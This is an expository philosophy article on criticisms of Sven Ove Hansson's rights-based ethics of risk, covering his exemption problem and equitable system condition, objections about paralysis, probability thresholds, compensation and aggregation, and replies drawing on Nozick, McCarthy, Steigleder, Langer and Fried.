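# Criticisms of Sven Ove Hansson's rights-based ethics of risk, and the replies

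## Hansson's right against risk and the conditions for overriding it

Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, published a theory of the ethics of risk in 2003 and later revised it. According to the theory, everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but this right is overridden when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed.

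Hansson's theory sets out when one person may expose another to risk. People do this constantly. A driver puts pedestrians at a small risk of injury, a factory owner puts the neighbours at a small risk of disease, and usually no one is harmed. Most moral theories were developed for acts with known results, such as killing or stealing. Hansson objects that they offer no good way to judge acts that only might turn out badly.

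In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), Hansson lists five common uses of "risk". One is the probability of an unwanted event. Another, standard in professional risk analysis, is that probability multiplied by a measure of how bad the event would be. His right applies to any situation in which something bad may or may not happen, whether or not the risk can be quantified. A *risk imposition* is an act that exposes another person to a possible harm of this kind. In a note, Hansson leaves open whether a person who risks an outcome must raise its probability or need only contribute to its causes, and whether someone can risk an outcome without being able to know about that contribution.

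### A wrong without a harm

Russian roulette gives a clear reason to think that imposing a risk can be wrong even when no harm follows. With one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, pulling the trigger after a spin has a one-in-six chance of firing a shot. *Risk, Overdiagnosis and Ethical Justifications* (Rogers, Entwistle and Carter 2019) compares two ways of playing. A player who aims at his own head does not seem to wrong anybody, but a player who aims at an unsuspecting victim seems to wrong her, even if the hammer falls on an empty chamber.

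If the victim is asleep, she feels no fear, never learns what happened, and wakes exactly as she would have if nobody had entered the room. This is a *pure risk imposition*, meaning that the harm never occurs and the risk has no other bad effect. Nothing bad results, so the outcome cannot explain any wrong done to her. If the player has wronged her, he did so by exposing her to the risk, and a right against such exposure is a natural way to account for that.

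The case is good but not conclusive evidence for such a right. One could blame the player for being callous and reckless without accepting that the sleeper had any claim against him. Rogers and colleagues also call the example artificial, because it leaves out the benefits that weigh against risks in ordinary life. At most, then, the case supports some claim against exposure, but it is little evidence of what can outweigh that claim.

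Rogers and colleagues also ask whether the player would do less wrong if the gun had a thousand chambers and still only one bullet. Robert Nozick had raised the general question in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974): if a certain harm would violate someone's rights, how low can its probability be before imposing the risk no longer violates them? If any probability is enough, however low, then anyone who drives through a town violates the rights of everybody who lives there. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, observes that many philosophers accept a right against risk imposition but run into notorious puzzles when they try to spell it out. Hansson agrees that the right cannot cover every small probability without exception, but he does not think a numerical cut-off would solve the problem.

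### The exemption problem

Hansson begins by replacing the older question about risk, which he calls the causal dilution problem. That question is how to extend a moral theory's verdicts on acts with known results to acts with uncertain ones. Hansson thinks it matters who creates a risk, who bears it, with what intention and with whose consent, whereas philosophers who take the older approach usually assume that the value and probability of each possible outcome suffice. A woman who gambles with her own life to make a fortune does something morally different from a woman who gambles with somebody else's, even at identical odds. Hansson's entry *Risk* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2007, last revised December 2022) has another example, in which one person throws a brick from a high building at somebody below and another throws a brick without first checking whether anybody is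 there. It is not obvious that a calculation of probabilities can express the moral difference between them.

He therefore wants ethics to focus more on the verb "to risk" than on the noun "a risk". He suggests that the dispute over nuclear power was partly a clash between the two. Supporters stressed how small the risks were, while opponents questioned the act of risking an improbable catastrophe.

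Hansson reformulates the problem around the act of exposing someone to risk. He assumes that each person has a prima facie moral right that others not expose her to a risk of negative impact, such as damage to her health or property. The *exemption problem* is his name for the question of which conditions override this right and so permit the exposure.

A prima facie right, or *defeasible right*, holds by default but can be overridden by strong enough reasons. To *infringe* a right is to act against it, with or without good reason, while to *violate* it is to do so without sufficient justification. A careful driver who passes a pedestrian infringes her right against risk but does not violate it if the conditions for an exemption hold. Hansson adds in a note that these conditions should override the right, not cancel it. The pedestrian therefore keeps her right, and the driver may still owe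 her something because of it, an idea Hansson had developed with Martin Peterson in 2001.

### Five attempts at a rule

Hansson works towards his answer through five rules. The first lets one person expose another to a risk whenever a benefit outweighs it, no matter who receives the benefit. He objects with the example of a polluting plant in Sweden. The economic gains to the Swedish population as a whole exceed the total health risk, but the people who live beside the plant bear all of that risk and get a much smaller share of the gains. The first rule still permits the plant because it relies on *aggregation*, which means adding up benefits and harms to different people regardless of who bears them. Hansson makes the same objection to maximising expected utility, the standard rule of decision theory.

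His second rule goes to the other extreme by requiring that the exposed person herself receive a benefit greater than her risk. That protects the plant's neighbours, but it would also rule out ordinary driving. A resident of Stockholm gains nothing from a stranger being allowed to drive there, yet his driving raises her chances of an accident and of disease from polluted air. He gains nothing from her driving either, so each could forbid the other to drive. The same reasoning would stop almost all technological activity.

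The second rule leaves no room for exchange. The resident tolerates the stranger's driving, he tolerates hers, and Hansson supposes that both benefit overall. The third rule therefore keeps the permission in the second and also allows an exposure if it belongs to a system in which several people face the same risk and the exposed person's benefit from the system outweighs the risk to her. This added permission depends on the whole system rather than the single exposure, so the resident can gain from a practice in which both may drive, even though any single trip by the stranger is a loss to her.

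The third rule permits trade only in risks of the same kind, apples for apples but not apples for pears, as Hansson puts it. An example with two factories shows why this is too narrow. Anna lives near a factory whose emissions carry a very small risk to her health. She never uses its product, but Bo does. Bo lives far away, near a factory that emits different chemicals and makes a product that Anna uses and he does not. If, for illustration, each exposure does 1 unit of harm to the person exposed and each product gives its user 3 units of benefit, Anna and Bo both end up 2 units ahead. The third rule still forbids both exposures, because Anna and Bo face different risks and neither benefits from the factory nearby.

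The fourth rule drops the demand for sameness and requires only that the exposure be part of a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. It allows the exchange between Anna and Bo, and much longer chains in which nobody could say whose risk produces whose benefit. Hansson says that it allows everything the third rule allows and more. That is true only if a one-off exposure purely for the exposed person's own good counts as part of a "social system", which he does not discuss.

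A system can work to everyone's advantage and still be grossly unfair. Hansson imagines a workforce divided into a higher class that leads a protected life and a lower class that faces large risks at work. Members of the higher class profit greatly from the arrangement, while those of the lower class are only marginally better off than they would be outside society. If the arrangement is worth 100 units to a member of the higher class and 1 unit to a member of the lower, it satisfies the fourth rule, which requires only that both figures be above zero.

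The fifth rule, the *equitable system condition*, therefore adds a requirement of justice. Nobody may expose a person to a risk unless the exposure belongs to an "equitable social system of risk-taking" from which she herself benefits. She can demand a fair share of the advantages, not merely some advantage. Hansson called this his preliminary proposal and said that it needed further specification, both for theory and for use in concrete cases, and he did not say how large a share is fair.

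### What has to be justified

Hansson contrasts the fifth rule with the dominant test in risk analysis, under which a risk imposition is acceptable if its total benefits outweigh its total risks, with the badness of each outcome weighted by its probability. This test is close to the first rule, which he discarded. It also requires a different kind of justification from the fifth rule. Someone who uses the standard test to defend exposing Ms Smith to a risk needs reasons for accepting the risk itself, which would count the same if another person bore it, while someone who uses the fifth rule needs reasons for accepting that Ms Smith in particular is exposed to it.

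Under the standard test, the owner of the polluting plant has to show that the gains to the country exceed the expected damage to health. Under the fifth rule, the owner has to show each neighbour that the system to which this exposure belongs leaves her better off and gives her a fair share. The owner may well be able to do so, because the neighbours use roads, medicines and goods whose production puts other people at risk, and a fair system might include the plant. But other people's gains, however large, do not substitute for an advantage to her.

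However, the fifth rule does more than add a requirement to the standard test. The standard test applies to each risk imposition separately, whereas the equitable system condition applies to the system that the imposition is part of. Read literally, the condition could permit an exposure that does more harm than good, as long as the surrounding system is fair and benefits the person exposed. What the rule permits therefore depends heavily on what counts as one system and what counts as part of it.

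### How the wording changed

The condition is worded almost identically in the 2003 and 2004 papers. Hansson revised it substantially in chapter 6 of his book *The Ethics of Risk* (2013). The new criterion, which Rogers and colleagues reproduce, has two parts. First, the exposure must belong to a "persistently justice-seeking" social practice of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage, and she must accept the practice de facto by using its advantages. Second, she must have as much influence over her exposure as everyone in a similar position can have without losing the social benefits that justify the exposure.

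"Justice-seeking" is a weaker demand than "equitable". Rogers and colleagues explain that Hansson does not require a perfectly just distribution of risks, partly because it is unclear what that would be. The practice must aim at justice, and in particular at limiting the risks of people who already suffer other social and economic disadvantages. The two-class workforce would presumably still fail, because nothing in its description suggests movement towards a fairer division. A society with the same division and a serious, lasting effort at reform might pass. Along with the change from "system" to "practice", Hansson recommends weighing risks and benefits within sectors such as transport or healthcare, since nobody can trace exchanges of risk through an entire society. This makes the test easier to use, but it also makes exchanges that cross sectors harder to count.

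The two other additions make the criterion more demanding. The five rules of 2004 do not require the exposed person to agree to anything, so a benevolent dictator could have satisfied all of them. The clause on influence rules out both the dictator and the opposite case, in which each individual sets her own terms and so blocks the practice for everyone. Under the clause on acceptance, a person accepts the risks of traffic just by driving to work, without expressly consenting. Hansson rejects actual consent as a general standard because it would give everyone a veto.

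The two versions also differ in logical form. Under the fifth rule, from 2004, nobody may impose a risk *unless* the condition holds, so the condition is necessary. Under the 2013 version, an exposure is acceptable *if* the conditions hold, which makes them sufficient. Read strictly, an exposure that fails the 2013 test might still be permissible on some other ground, while one that fails the fifth rule could not be. Hansson probably meant the condition to be both necessary and sufficient, since he called the fifth rule a general criterion for accepting risks, but neither version's wording settles this.

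The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, revised nine years after the book, cites the book but keeps the older phrase "equitable social system" and leaves out the clauses on acceptance and influence. It also presents the condition more cautiously, as part of a solution to the exemption problem. It adds that we can require such a system to remove, or compensate for, social inequalities that arise from disease and disability. This addition matters for an account built on exchange because a person whose eyesight keeps her from driving bears the risks of other people's cars but cannot use the matching permission herself.

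The 2012 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry already included that provision, but a sentence about small probabilities has since changed. In the earlier text, the right had to be one that reasons can override "when the increases in probability are small". In the current text, they can override it in some such cases but not necessarily all, so a low probability is no longer enough by itself to excuse the person who imposes the risk.

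## Whether a right against risk would forbid ordinary life

Nearly everything people do puts somebody else at some risk, so a right against risk that never gave way would leave almost nothing permissible. Philosophers call this objection the *problem of paralysis*. The argument is short:

1. Everyone has a right that others not expose them to risk.
2. Nearly every act exposes somebody else to some risk.
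3. Any act that infringes a right is impermissible.
4. So nearly every act is impermissible.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and it is hard to deny that risk is everywhere. Smith gives the example of a man who makes toast. There is some chance, perhaps one in billions, that his toaster starts a fire that kills his neighbour, so he exposes the neighbour to a risk each time he uses it.

Hansson uses a version of this objection himself. He considers a strict theory under which your right that I not kill you includes a right that I do nothing with any chance of killing you. He rejects it because it "would make human society impossible". *Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights*, a Stockholm University research project description, traces the objection to Nozick and also finds it in the work of the philosophers Peter Railton, Dennis McKerlie and Judith Jarvis Thomson. All four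 wrote between 1974 and 1990, before Hansson proposed his right against risk, and doubted that anyone could defend a right of that kind.

According to the same description, Nozick ran into trouble because he assumed that rights are absolute and that the right against a risk is as strong as the right against the harm itself. A defender of a right against risk can give up either assumption, or can limit the right to larger risks.

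### Probability thresholds

The simplest solution is to limit the right to risks above a certain probability. This fits common opinion. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* points out that most people think it unacceptable to drive with a one-in-ten chance of running over a pedestrian, but acceptable if the chance is one in a billion. If the threshold lies between these probabilities, the man with the toaster infringes nobody's right.

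Nozick replied that the natural rights tradition cannot justify a probability threshold below which imposing a risk violates no rights. In that tradition, stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. If there is no minimum size of harm, it is hard to see why there should be a minimum probability. Hansson accepts Nozick's conclusion, though he admits that the analogy is imperfect, since a theory may treat a small chance of a large harm differently from a small harm. Traditional rights protect each person without compromise. A theory built on that idea provides no basis for calling a one-in-a-million risk negligible and a one-in-a-thousand risk serious, so any threshold would have to come from outside the theory.

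*Risk Ethics* notes that a fixed threshold also takes no account of benefits. An ambulance driver and a joyrider who create the same risk fall on the same side of the threshold.

Even an arbitrary limit would be hard to apply. According to Hansson, the usual proposals for a negligible risk of death are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. But studies of disease in human populations can reliably detect an increase only if it is at least about a tenth of the existing rate. The lifetime risk of dying from a common disease such as lung cancer or coronary disease is roughly one in ten, so even the most sensitive studies can miss an added risk of 1 in 100. A factory could exceed the 1-in-100,000 limit a thousandfold without anyone being able to show it. Hansson uses this gap to argue for safety factors in regulation, but it also makes it hard to tell whether a neighbour's right against risk applies.

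Thresholds also give wrong results. Smith imagines 100,000 revolvers with a single bullet among them. A player picks one at random, spins the cylinder, aims at an unsuspecting victim and pulls the trigger. With six chambers in each gun, the chance of a shot is 1 in 600,000. If the right covered only risks above 1 in 500,000, it would not protect the victim. Yet the player's enjoyment would not justify his act, and a bystander could permissibly use force to stop him.

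A different problem arises when a risk falls on many people. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, adapts an example from McKerlie about a man who wants to get rid of a poisonous chemical. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbour faces a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people each face a risk of 1 in 1,000,000. If the threshold for infringing a right lies between these two figures, using the pond infringes a right and using the river does not, even though the expected number of deaths is one for the river and 0.00001 for the pond. McKerlie concluded that theories of rights handle risk badly in general, but McCarthy blames the threshold. If each of the million people has a right, however weak, their rights together might make a stronger case against using the river. He concedes that nobody has a clear account of how rights add up, so he regards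 the example as support for his view, not proof.

Smith keeps a threshold but counts a risk as high if the harm would be a normal result of the act, meaning that it would need no special explanation. If the player shoots his victim, no special explanation is needed, because the bullet had to be in some chamber. If the toaster kills the neighbour, the death needs one, such as faulty wiring or a failure to raise the alarm. The right therefore covers roulette with any number of revolvers but not making toast. The account also removes the oddity about the river, because if it would be normal for somebody downstream to come to harm, there must be some particular person for whom it would be normal.

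It is less clear that this proposal would permit driving. A fatal crash usually has a special explanation, but exhaust fumes slightly raise the chance of disease for everyone in a town. If a few residents in a million fall ill, that looks more like a lottery result, which needs no special explanation, than like a toaster fire, which does. Smith's right against risk might then cover ordinary exhaust fumes, and its defender would still need to say when other reasons can override it.

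### A right that can give way

Hansson holds that people have a right against risks of every size, but denies that every infringement of it is impermissible. McCarthy has a good example of a permissible infringement. A man suddenly needs a small amount of a drug to save his life, and the only supply within reach belongs to someone who has plenty and is away on holiday. He may take what he needs, even though the owner has a right that he not do so.

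One could reply that the owner only had a right against *impermissible* taking. McCarthy answers that such a right explains nothing, since it amounts to saying that taking the drug is permissible when it is permissible. The man who took the drug also owes the owner something afterwards, which he would not if it had belonged to nobody. The natural explanation is that he justifiably infringed the owner's right.

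The example shows that infringing a right is sometimes permissible, which is enough to block the argument for paralysis as stated. It does not show that driving and making toast are justified infringements. Showing that requires an account of what can override the right, and McCarthy and Hansson disagree about this.

McCarthy holds, roughly, that infringing a right is permissible if the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person who holds it. He measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability, so a 0.1 chance of a 10-unit harm and a 0.01 chance of a 100-unit harm are each a burden of 1 unit. Very small risks need very little good to justify them, so a Sunday drive for pleasure is permissible. Speeding normally isn't, though it may be if the driver is taking a badly injured person to hospital.

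Shelly Kagan had described a similar sliding scale in *The Limits of Morality* (1989) and thought it the only way for a defender of rights to avoid paralysis. His version is looser, because doubling the risk need not exactly double the good required.

Hansson cannot accept either version as it stands, because both allow the driver's pleasure to count directly against the pedestrian's risk. In his theory, the drive must belong to a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the pedestrian herself. This gives him a better answer to two objections than McCarthy has, although neither objection was aimed at Hansson.

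The first concerns trivial reasons. Smith objects that if a wish for toast can override the neighbour's right, the right counts for very little. Someone can accept that a right gives way in the drug case, where a life is at stake, but deny that it gives way to a wish for toast. McCarthy suspects that discomfort about trivial infringements is left over from the belief that rights are absolute. That may be so, but his theory does let a small pleasure override a right. In Hansson's theory, the neighbour's right is overridden because she is better off living among people who may use electrical appliances, as she may herself. This reason is much weightier than a wish for toast, and it concerns her own interests.

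The other objection compares a Sunday drive with a game of roulette in which a million-chamber gun is aimed at someone else. Both might carry a one-in-a-million risk of death and give the same pleasure, yet only the game seems wrong. McCarthy suggests that the player intends the risk, whereas the driver merely foresees it. Smith replies with the example of a man with a broken toaster who plays roulette on his neighbour only because somebody has promised him toast for it. The man doesn't wish to endanger his neighbour, but his act is hardly better. Hansson's condition separates the drive from the game without reference to intentions, since the roulette is not part of any arrangement that benefits the victim.

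The condition avoids general paralysis, but it can still let one person outside the system stop an activity that benefits almost everyone else. Suppose a woman lives alone under a flight path, never flies and buys nothing that travels by air. Aviation exposes her to a small risk without benefiting her. If the relevant system is the whole economy, including the hospital she may need one day, she probably gains from it and the planes may fly. If it is transport alone, as the sector-by-sector approach of Hansson's 2013 book suggests, she may not gain. She would then keep her right against the risk and could ground every plane that passes over her house. Hansson can avoid this by defining the system broadly, but that makes it harder to say who gains from what.

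### Compensation and other debts

In the drug example, the man had to compensate for what he took. If every justified infringement creates a similar duty, the driver owes compensation to everyone she passes, and the man with the toaster owes it to his neighbours. Ordinary acts would be permissible, but people could not afford to compensate everyone they put at risk, so they would still be unable to act.

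This objection applies most directly to McCarthy, who accepts that, very roughly and other things being equal, anyone who infringes a right must compensate the person who holds it. He acknowledges that this is a difficulty, because hardly anybody thinks that people owe compensation merely for imposing a risk that came to nothing.

A duty to compensate could require the driver to pay each person for the exposure itself, or to pay only if somebody comes to harm. In the first case, the sums might be tiny for a one-in-a-million risk, but she would have to find everyone along her route, and the search alone would keep her off the road. In the second, she would rarely owe anything, but a single debt could ruin her, and someone without the means to pay might have to stay at home. She also could not compensate a person she had killed.

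Insurance provides much of this compensation for motorists. Endörfer sees compensation for the resulting harms as an important part of a compromise over highly beneficial activities, where outright prohibition would sacrifice too much. Compensation works less well where nobody can identify the victims. In Hansson's example, 1,000 people breathe in a substance that raises their rate of leukaemia from 1 to 1.5 per cent. About fifteen of them fall ill, but about ten of those would have fallen ill anyway, and no one can tell which five have a claim.

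In Hansson's theory an overridden right does not disappear, so he cannot simply deny that those who impose risks owe something to the people exposed. This is the main difference between his solution and a threshold, below which there is no right and nobody owes anything. The obligation need not be to pay money, however. In *Rights, risks, and residual obligations*, Hansson and Peterson (2001) distinguish five main types of obligation that those who impose risks can have: to pay compensation, keep people informed, make improvements, find out more about the risk and take a proper attitude towards it. A chemical plant might owe its neighbours information about its emissions and a serious effort to reduce them, whether or not it also owes them money.

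That paper came out before Hansson's full theory, so it is not a reply to later critics, but it weakens the objection. A right against risk would create unaffordable debts only if every infringement had to be compensated, and Hansson and Peterson treat compensation as one kind of obligation among several. The equitable system condition weakens the objection further, because a person whom others may expose to risk under that condition already gets a fair share of the advantages in return. Paying her separately for each exposure would compensate her twice.

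Some of the difficulty remains, because the other obligations could be even more burdensome than paying. People would not make toast, for example, if they first had to study the fire risk and inform the whole street. Hansson and Peterson propose residual obligations as a way to resolve, "at least in part", the conflict between individuals' rights and those of industries and other large organisations. Such organisations can employ people to measure emissions and answer letters, but for private persons the duties have to shrink with the risk. McCarthy limits the duty to seek consent in a similar way. Someone about to infringe a right should ask first, unless asking would be unduly onerous, as it often is when a very small risk falls on very many people. Hansson could apply the same limit to communication and research, and leave most of that work to product standards bodies and fire inspectors.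 With that limit, the compensation objection does not revive the worry that a right against risk would paralyse ordinary life.

### The agent's own right to act

Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, starts from the fact that the driver who imposes risks on others has rights too. A ban on all risky acts would restrict her freedom so severely that it might infringe those rights. Steigleder therefore proposes that every person has a right that others not expose her to risks of relevant harm without sufficient reasons, and also a right, within certain limits, to perform acts that impose risks on others.

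He uses them to distinguish risks to well-being, or *W-risks*, from risks to freedom, or *F-risks*. A risk is a W-risk if permitting everyone to impose it would do too much damage to the well-being of those affected. It is an F-risk if prohibiting everyone from imposing it would do too much damage to the freedom of those who act. Ordinary careful driving would presumably be an F-risk, and exposing a neighbourhood to a strong poison a W-risk. Anyone who imposes a W-risk needs a sufficient reason, whereas freedom is itself a reason to permit an F-risk.

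Hansson has to find some advantage for the woman under the flight path, while Steigleder can justify the risk to her by appealing directly to the freedom of the people who fly. On Steigleder's view, the woman may therefore have to bear a risk from which she gains nothing, which is what Hansson wanted to prevent.

Steigleder expects the complaint that phrases like "sufficient reasons" and "within certain limits" leave his principles empty. He replies that the principles give a direction, and that a more general theory of rights has to fill the gaps. He also considers whether the agent's right is redundant, because her freedom could count among the sufficient reasons for imposing a risk. He allows that it might, but thinks stating the right separately draws attention to something easy to overlook.

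If so, Hansson can adopt much of the proposal. His treatment of traffic already counts the freedom to drive as an advantage each person gets in exchange for tolerating other drivers. The two theories differ mainly over people who are not part of that exchange. In those cases, Steigleder's theory avoids paralysis more easily, while Hansson's gives the person at risk stronger protection.

### Whether the right adds a second wrong

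All these solutions leave some right against risk in place. Langer's dissertation on the political theory of climate change, *Collective Domination* (2020), attacks the right itself and names Hansson. Langer begins with two plausible claims about Russian roulette: that the game is wrong whether or not the gun fires, and that it is wrong only because the gun might have fired. The claims seem to conflict, since the possible shot appears both irrelevant and all-important, but an explanation has to fit both.

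Langer argues that earlier authors failed because they added a second bad consequence to the harm risked. The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein treats the risk itself as a harm, and fellow legal philosopher John Oberdiek holds that it does a "nonmaterial harm" to the person's autonomy. Langer groups Hansson's claim that the player violates a right with these views. If the player pleads that nothing happened, Langer says, the natural answer is that something terrible could have happened, not that a different, less visible injury did happen. If the gun does fire, these authors have to say that the victim has suffered two separate harms, and that the less visible one explains why the game was wrong.

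This is a serious problem for Finkelstein and Oberdiek, who claim that the risk itself affects the victim. Parr and Slavny (2019), in *What's Wrong with Risk?*, also object to explaining the wrong through harm or lost autonomy. But Hansson's right does not depend on any such effect. A trespasser who walks across a garden and leaves no trace infringes the owner's right, even if he injures neither the owner nor the lawn. In the same way, the player infringed the sleeper's right by aiming a gun at her and pulling the trigger, even though he did not harm her.

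Steigleder argues that the right against exposure to risk follows from the right against harm, whether or not the exposure is itself a harm. He gives the case of a man who picks up a pistol without knowing whether it is loaded, aims it at a companion and pulls the trigger. The magazine turns out to be empty, so there was never any objective danger. Steigleder holds that the man still should not have done it, because a reasonable person would have had to assume that the pistol could be loaded.

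It is also not absurd to say that, if the gun fires, the victim can complain both that the player shot her and that he should not have taken the chance. The complaints overlap, since taking the chance was objectionable because she might be shot. Hansson builds this connection into the right by making the possible harm part of what the right is about, as Langer's second claim requires.

Langer's solution is also closer to Hansson's than he suggests. He proposes that the wrong depends on what could happen as well as on what does. Freedom is similar on a widely held view, since a person is free to leave a room only if she could leave it, whether or not she tries. On Langer's proposal, roulette is wrong because the gun fires in some relevant possible course of events, and the more probable the shot, the closer that possibility is to what actually happens. A defender of Hansson can accept all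 of this and add that people have a right that others not bring such possibilities close to them. Langer has a stronger point when he asks why imposing a risk needs justification at all. In the 2004 paper Hansson takes the right for granted when he states the exemption problem, whereas Steigleder tries to derive it from the right not to be harmed.

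## Whether the right blocks trade-offs that save more people

A right against risk can cost lives. If the course of action that kills the fewest people puts one person in great danger, respecting that person's right may mean choosing a course that kills more. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can turn this into an objection to Hansson's theory:

1. Other things being equal, more expected deaths are worse than fewer.
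2. Hansson's rule can require the option with more expected deaths.
3. A rule that requires the worse option is mistaken.
4. So Hansson's rule is mistaken.

The expected number of deaths is the sum of everyone's probabilities of dying. Hansson can grant that ten deaths are worse than one, but he disputes the third premise, which relies on the assumption that totals determine what people may do to a particular person. He objects that expected utility theory treats people only as carriers of utilities, whose value does not depend on who carries them.

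His example of a polluting plant shows the effect. Suppose the plant brings each of ten million Swedes 1 unit of benefit and exposes each of its 1,000 neighbours to a health risk equivalent to losing 1,000 units. The gains total 10 million units and the losses 1 million, so the plant passes the standard test, although each neighbour loses a thousand times what she gains.

This is a good reason to distrust totals when many small gains outweigh a few grave risks, but a weaker one when lives are at stake on both sides. Thomas Scanlon treats the two situations differently, as Fried (2011) explains in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*. In Scanlon's best-known example, a man, Jones, lies in severe pain under live transmission wires, and freeing him would interrupt a World Cup broadcast for twenty minutes. Scanlon would free Jones no matter how many people are watching, but he lets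 numbers break the tie between equally serious harms. Someone who agrees with Scanlon can side with the plant's neighbours and still want to save ten people rather than one.

### The gas leak

Hansson's other main example does put lives at risk on both sides. Gas is leaking in the machine room of a chemical factory, and only one person there can repair the leak. If he goes in at once, he will fix it but then have a 0.9 chance of dying in an explosion. The alternative is to release the gas outside, which puts him in no particular danger but gives each of 10,000 people nearby a 0.001 chance of dying from it.

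Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths. Releasing the gas means 10, because it exposes each of 10,000 neighbours to a 0.001 risk of death. If the neighbours' risks are independent, the chance that the release kills nobody is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. It would almost always kill at least two people, while the repair can kill only one. Hansson accepts that sending the repairman is a fairly sure way to minimise actual deaths, but he holds that a rational decision-maker may refuse to send him because sending him would be unfair to a single individual and infringe his rights.

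Hansson argues only that the factory may release the gas, not that it *must*. But an appeal to rights cannot settle the matter alone, because the neighbours also have a right against risk, and the release infringes 10,000 such rights.

The independence assumption also matters, because neighbours who breathe the same cloud of gas may well live or die together. In the extreme case, there is a 0.001 chance that the wind carries the gas into town and all 10,000 die, and otherwise nobody dies. Each neighbour's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same as before. But releasing the gas now has a 99.9 per cent chance of killing nobody, compared with 10 per cent for the repair. This makes the release look much more reasonable, though for a reason unrelated to the repairman's rights.

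Fried's work suggests another explanation for sympathy with the repairman. She argues that the nearly certain death of a known person affects us strongly for psychological reasons, and that the difference between certain and probable harm has little moral importance. If ten million people receive a flu vaccine that kills one recipient in a million, the programme looks safe to each recipient, but it can also be described as causing about ten deaths. Similarly, in the gas leak case, we can picture the repairman but not the ten neighbours who would probably die.

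All 10,000 neighbours have a right against the exposure itself, even though nobody can tell which of them will die. So a possible defence of favouring known victims, which Hansson considers, does not help here. It holds that trapped miners may have a right to rescue, while "statistical" victims have no rights because they are nobody in particular.

### When every option infringes a right

In his 2004 paper, Hansson does not apply the fifth rule, his equitable system condition, to the gas leak. The result of applying it depends on the background.

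Suppose first that the repairman's job is well paid and well equipped, and that such leaks are so rare that the duty to go in adds only 1 in 100,000 to his risk of dying over a career. The job might then be part of a fair system that benefits him. If so, the rule would permit sending him. The neighbours might likewise benefit from a fair system of industry that includes emergency releases. If both systems are fair and benefit the people they put at risk, the rule permits both options and gives no reason to prefer 0.9 expected deaths to 10.

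Suppose only the release meets the condition, perhaps because the company underpays the repairman and hid the danger from him. The rule then forbids sending him and so requires the release, which confirms the consequentialist's second premise. A consequentialist can fairly reply that the company should be reformed, but that its treatment of its workers is a poor reason to let ten other people die tonight.

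If neither option meets the condition, the rule forbids both, even though the manager has to choose one. Hansson objects that actual consent helps little when every option carries risk, but his own rule has the same problem.

One could fill the gap by comparing people one at a time and protecting whoever faces the greatest risk. The repairman's 0.9 then outweighs each neighbour's 0.001, so the gas should be released. But the method would give the same result with a million neighbours and 1,000 expected deaths. Fried discusses a similar example by the philosopher Sophia Reibetanz, in which a hundred labourers work in a field with a hidden mine. Somebody could disarm the mine, but he would certainly catch pneumonia. If he doesn't, one of the labourers will suffer an injury ten times as bad. Each labourer's expected burden is only a tenth of the pneumonia, so under a one-by-one comparison he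 need not disarm the mine. Even defenders of the method find this unacceptable.

One could also add up the infringements, weighting each by the size of the risk. This gives 10 against 0.9, the same figures the consequentialist gets.

A solution closer to Hansson's concern with systems is to ask which practice would be better for each person. If the 10,001 people drew lots for the repairman's job, sending the repairman would give each of them a risk of about 1 in 11,000 per leak, against about 1 in 1,000 if the gas were released. The practice that kills fewer people would thus make everyone about eleven times safer. Real repairmen do not get their jobs by lot, so pay, equipment and a say in safety rules would have to make up for the danger. If these do, Hansson's theory can favour saving the greater number without counting the neighbours' gain as compensation for the repairman's loss.

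To handle the remaining case, the mistreated repairman, the theory needs a further principle for emergencies. The right is defeasible, so the theory can include one. But the fifth rule lets the right be overridden only for the sake of a fair and beneficial system, so Hansson would have to relax that rule.

### Whether expected deaths should decide

Hansson also questions why anyone should minimise expected deaths. The usual argument for doing so is that it produces the best results in the long run. In Hansson's example, a region expects 300 traffic deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. With so many separate accidents, random variation largely averages out, so compulsory belts will reliably save about 100 lives a year.

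Hansson thinks this argument fails for unique or very rare choices. He gives the example of choosing between a 0.001 chance of an accident that kills 50 people and a 0.1 chance of an accident that kills one. The expected deaths are 0.05 for the large accident and 0.1 for the small one, so risking the large one is the better choice under expected utility theory. But if the choice comes up only once, nobody can know which option will kill fewer people, and he sees no compelling reason to follow the theory.

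He is right that levelling out can take a very long time. Over a thousand independent choices of this kind, always risking the large accident would kill 50 people on average, and always risking the small one would kill 100. But there would be roughly a one-in-six chance that always risking the large accident killed more people.

Expected deaths may still be a good guide to a single choice. Anyone forced to play Russian roulette once should prefer one bullet to five, even though there will be no long run over which the odds average out. Hansson's pair of options also fits his argument poorly, because the option with fewer expected deaths is a hundred times less likely to kill anyone. The only reason to avoid that option is that its worst outcome is much worse.

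Consequentialists can also treat a rare choice as one of the many risky choices a society makes. Hansson accepts this up to a point, since safety rules for cars, taken as a group, could reasonably follow expected utility. But he points out that the result depends on the grouping. Protecting workers from radiation may get a different priority when grouped with other radiation problems than with other workplace problems. And some disasters, such as nuclear war, are too large to average out over any group of decisions.

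Another argument for adding up utilities does not rely on the long run. *Assessing risky social situations*, a paper in welfare economics, cites John Harsanyi's 1955 aggregation theorem. Roughly, if a society ranks risky prospects by expected utility, and its ranking respects each individual's own expected utility, then it must rank them by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem is a serious challenge to anyone who accepts expected utility but rejects aggregation. Hansson avoids this challenge because he rejects the requirement that society rank prospects by expected utility.

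Some consequentialists need no special theory of risk. In classical hedonism, the right act is the one that in fact produces the most happiness, whatever anyone could have predicted, and uncertainty is only a practical difficulty in finding it. Hansson objects that such a theory cannot guide action. He imagines an engineer who leaves a bridge unreinforced before a heavy transport, despite a 50 per cent risk of collapse. If the bridge holds, the theory implies that she acted rightly. A hedonist can consistently reply that a theory of what makes acts right need not also be a method for making decisions. But this reply weakens the objection to Hansson, because the manager at the leaking factory needs to know what to do now. To guide that decision, the hedonist must add some rule about expected results, which Hansson can dispute.

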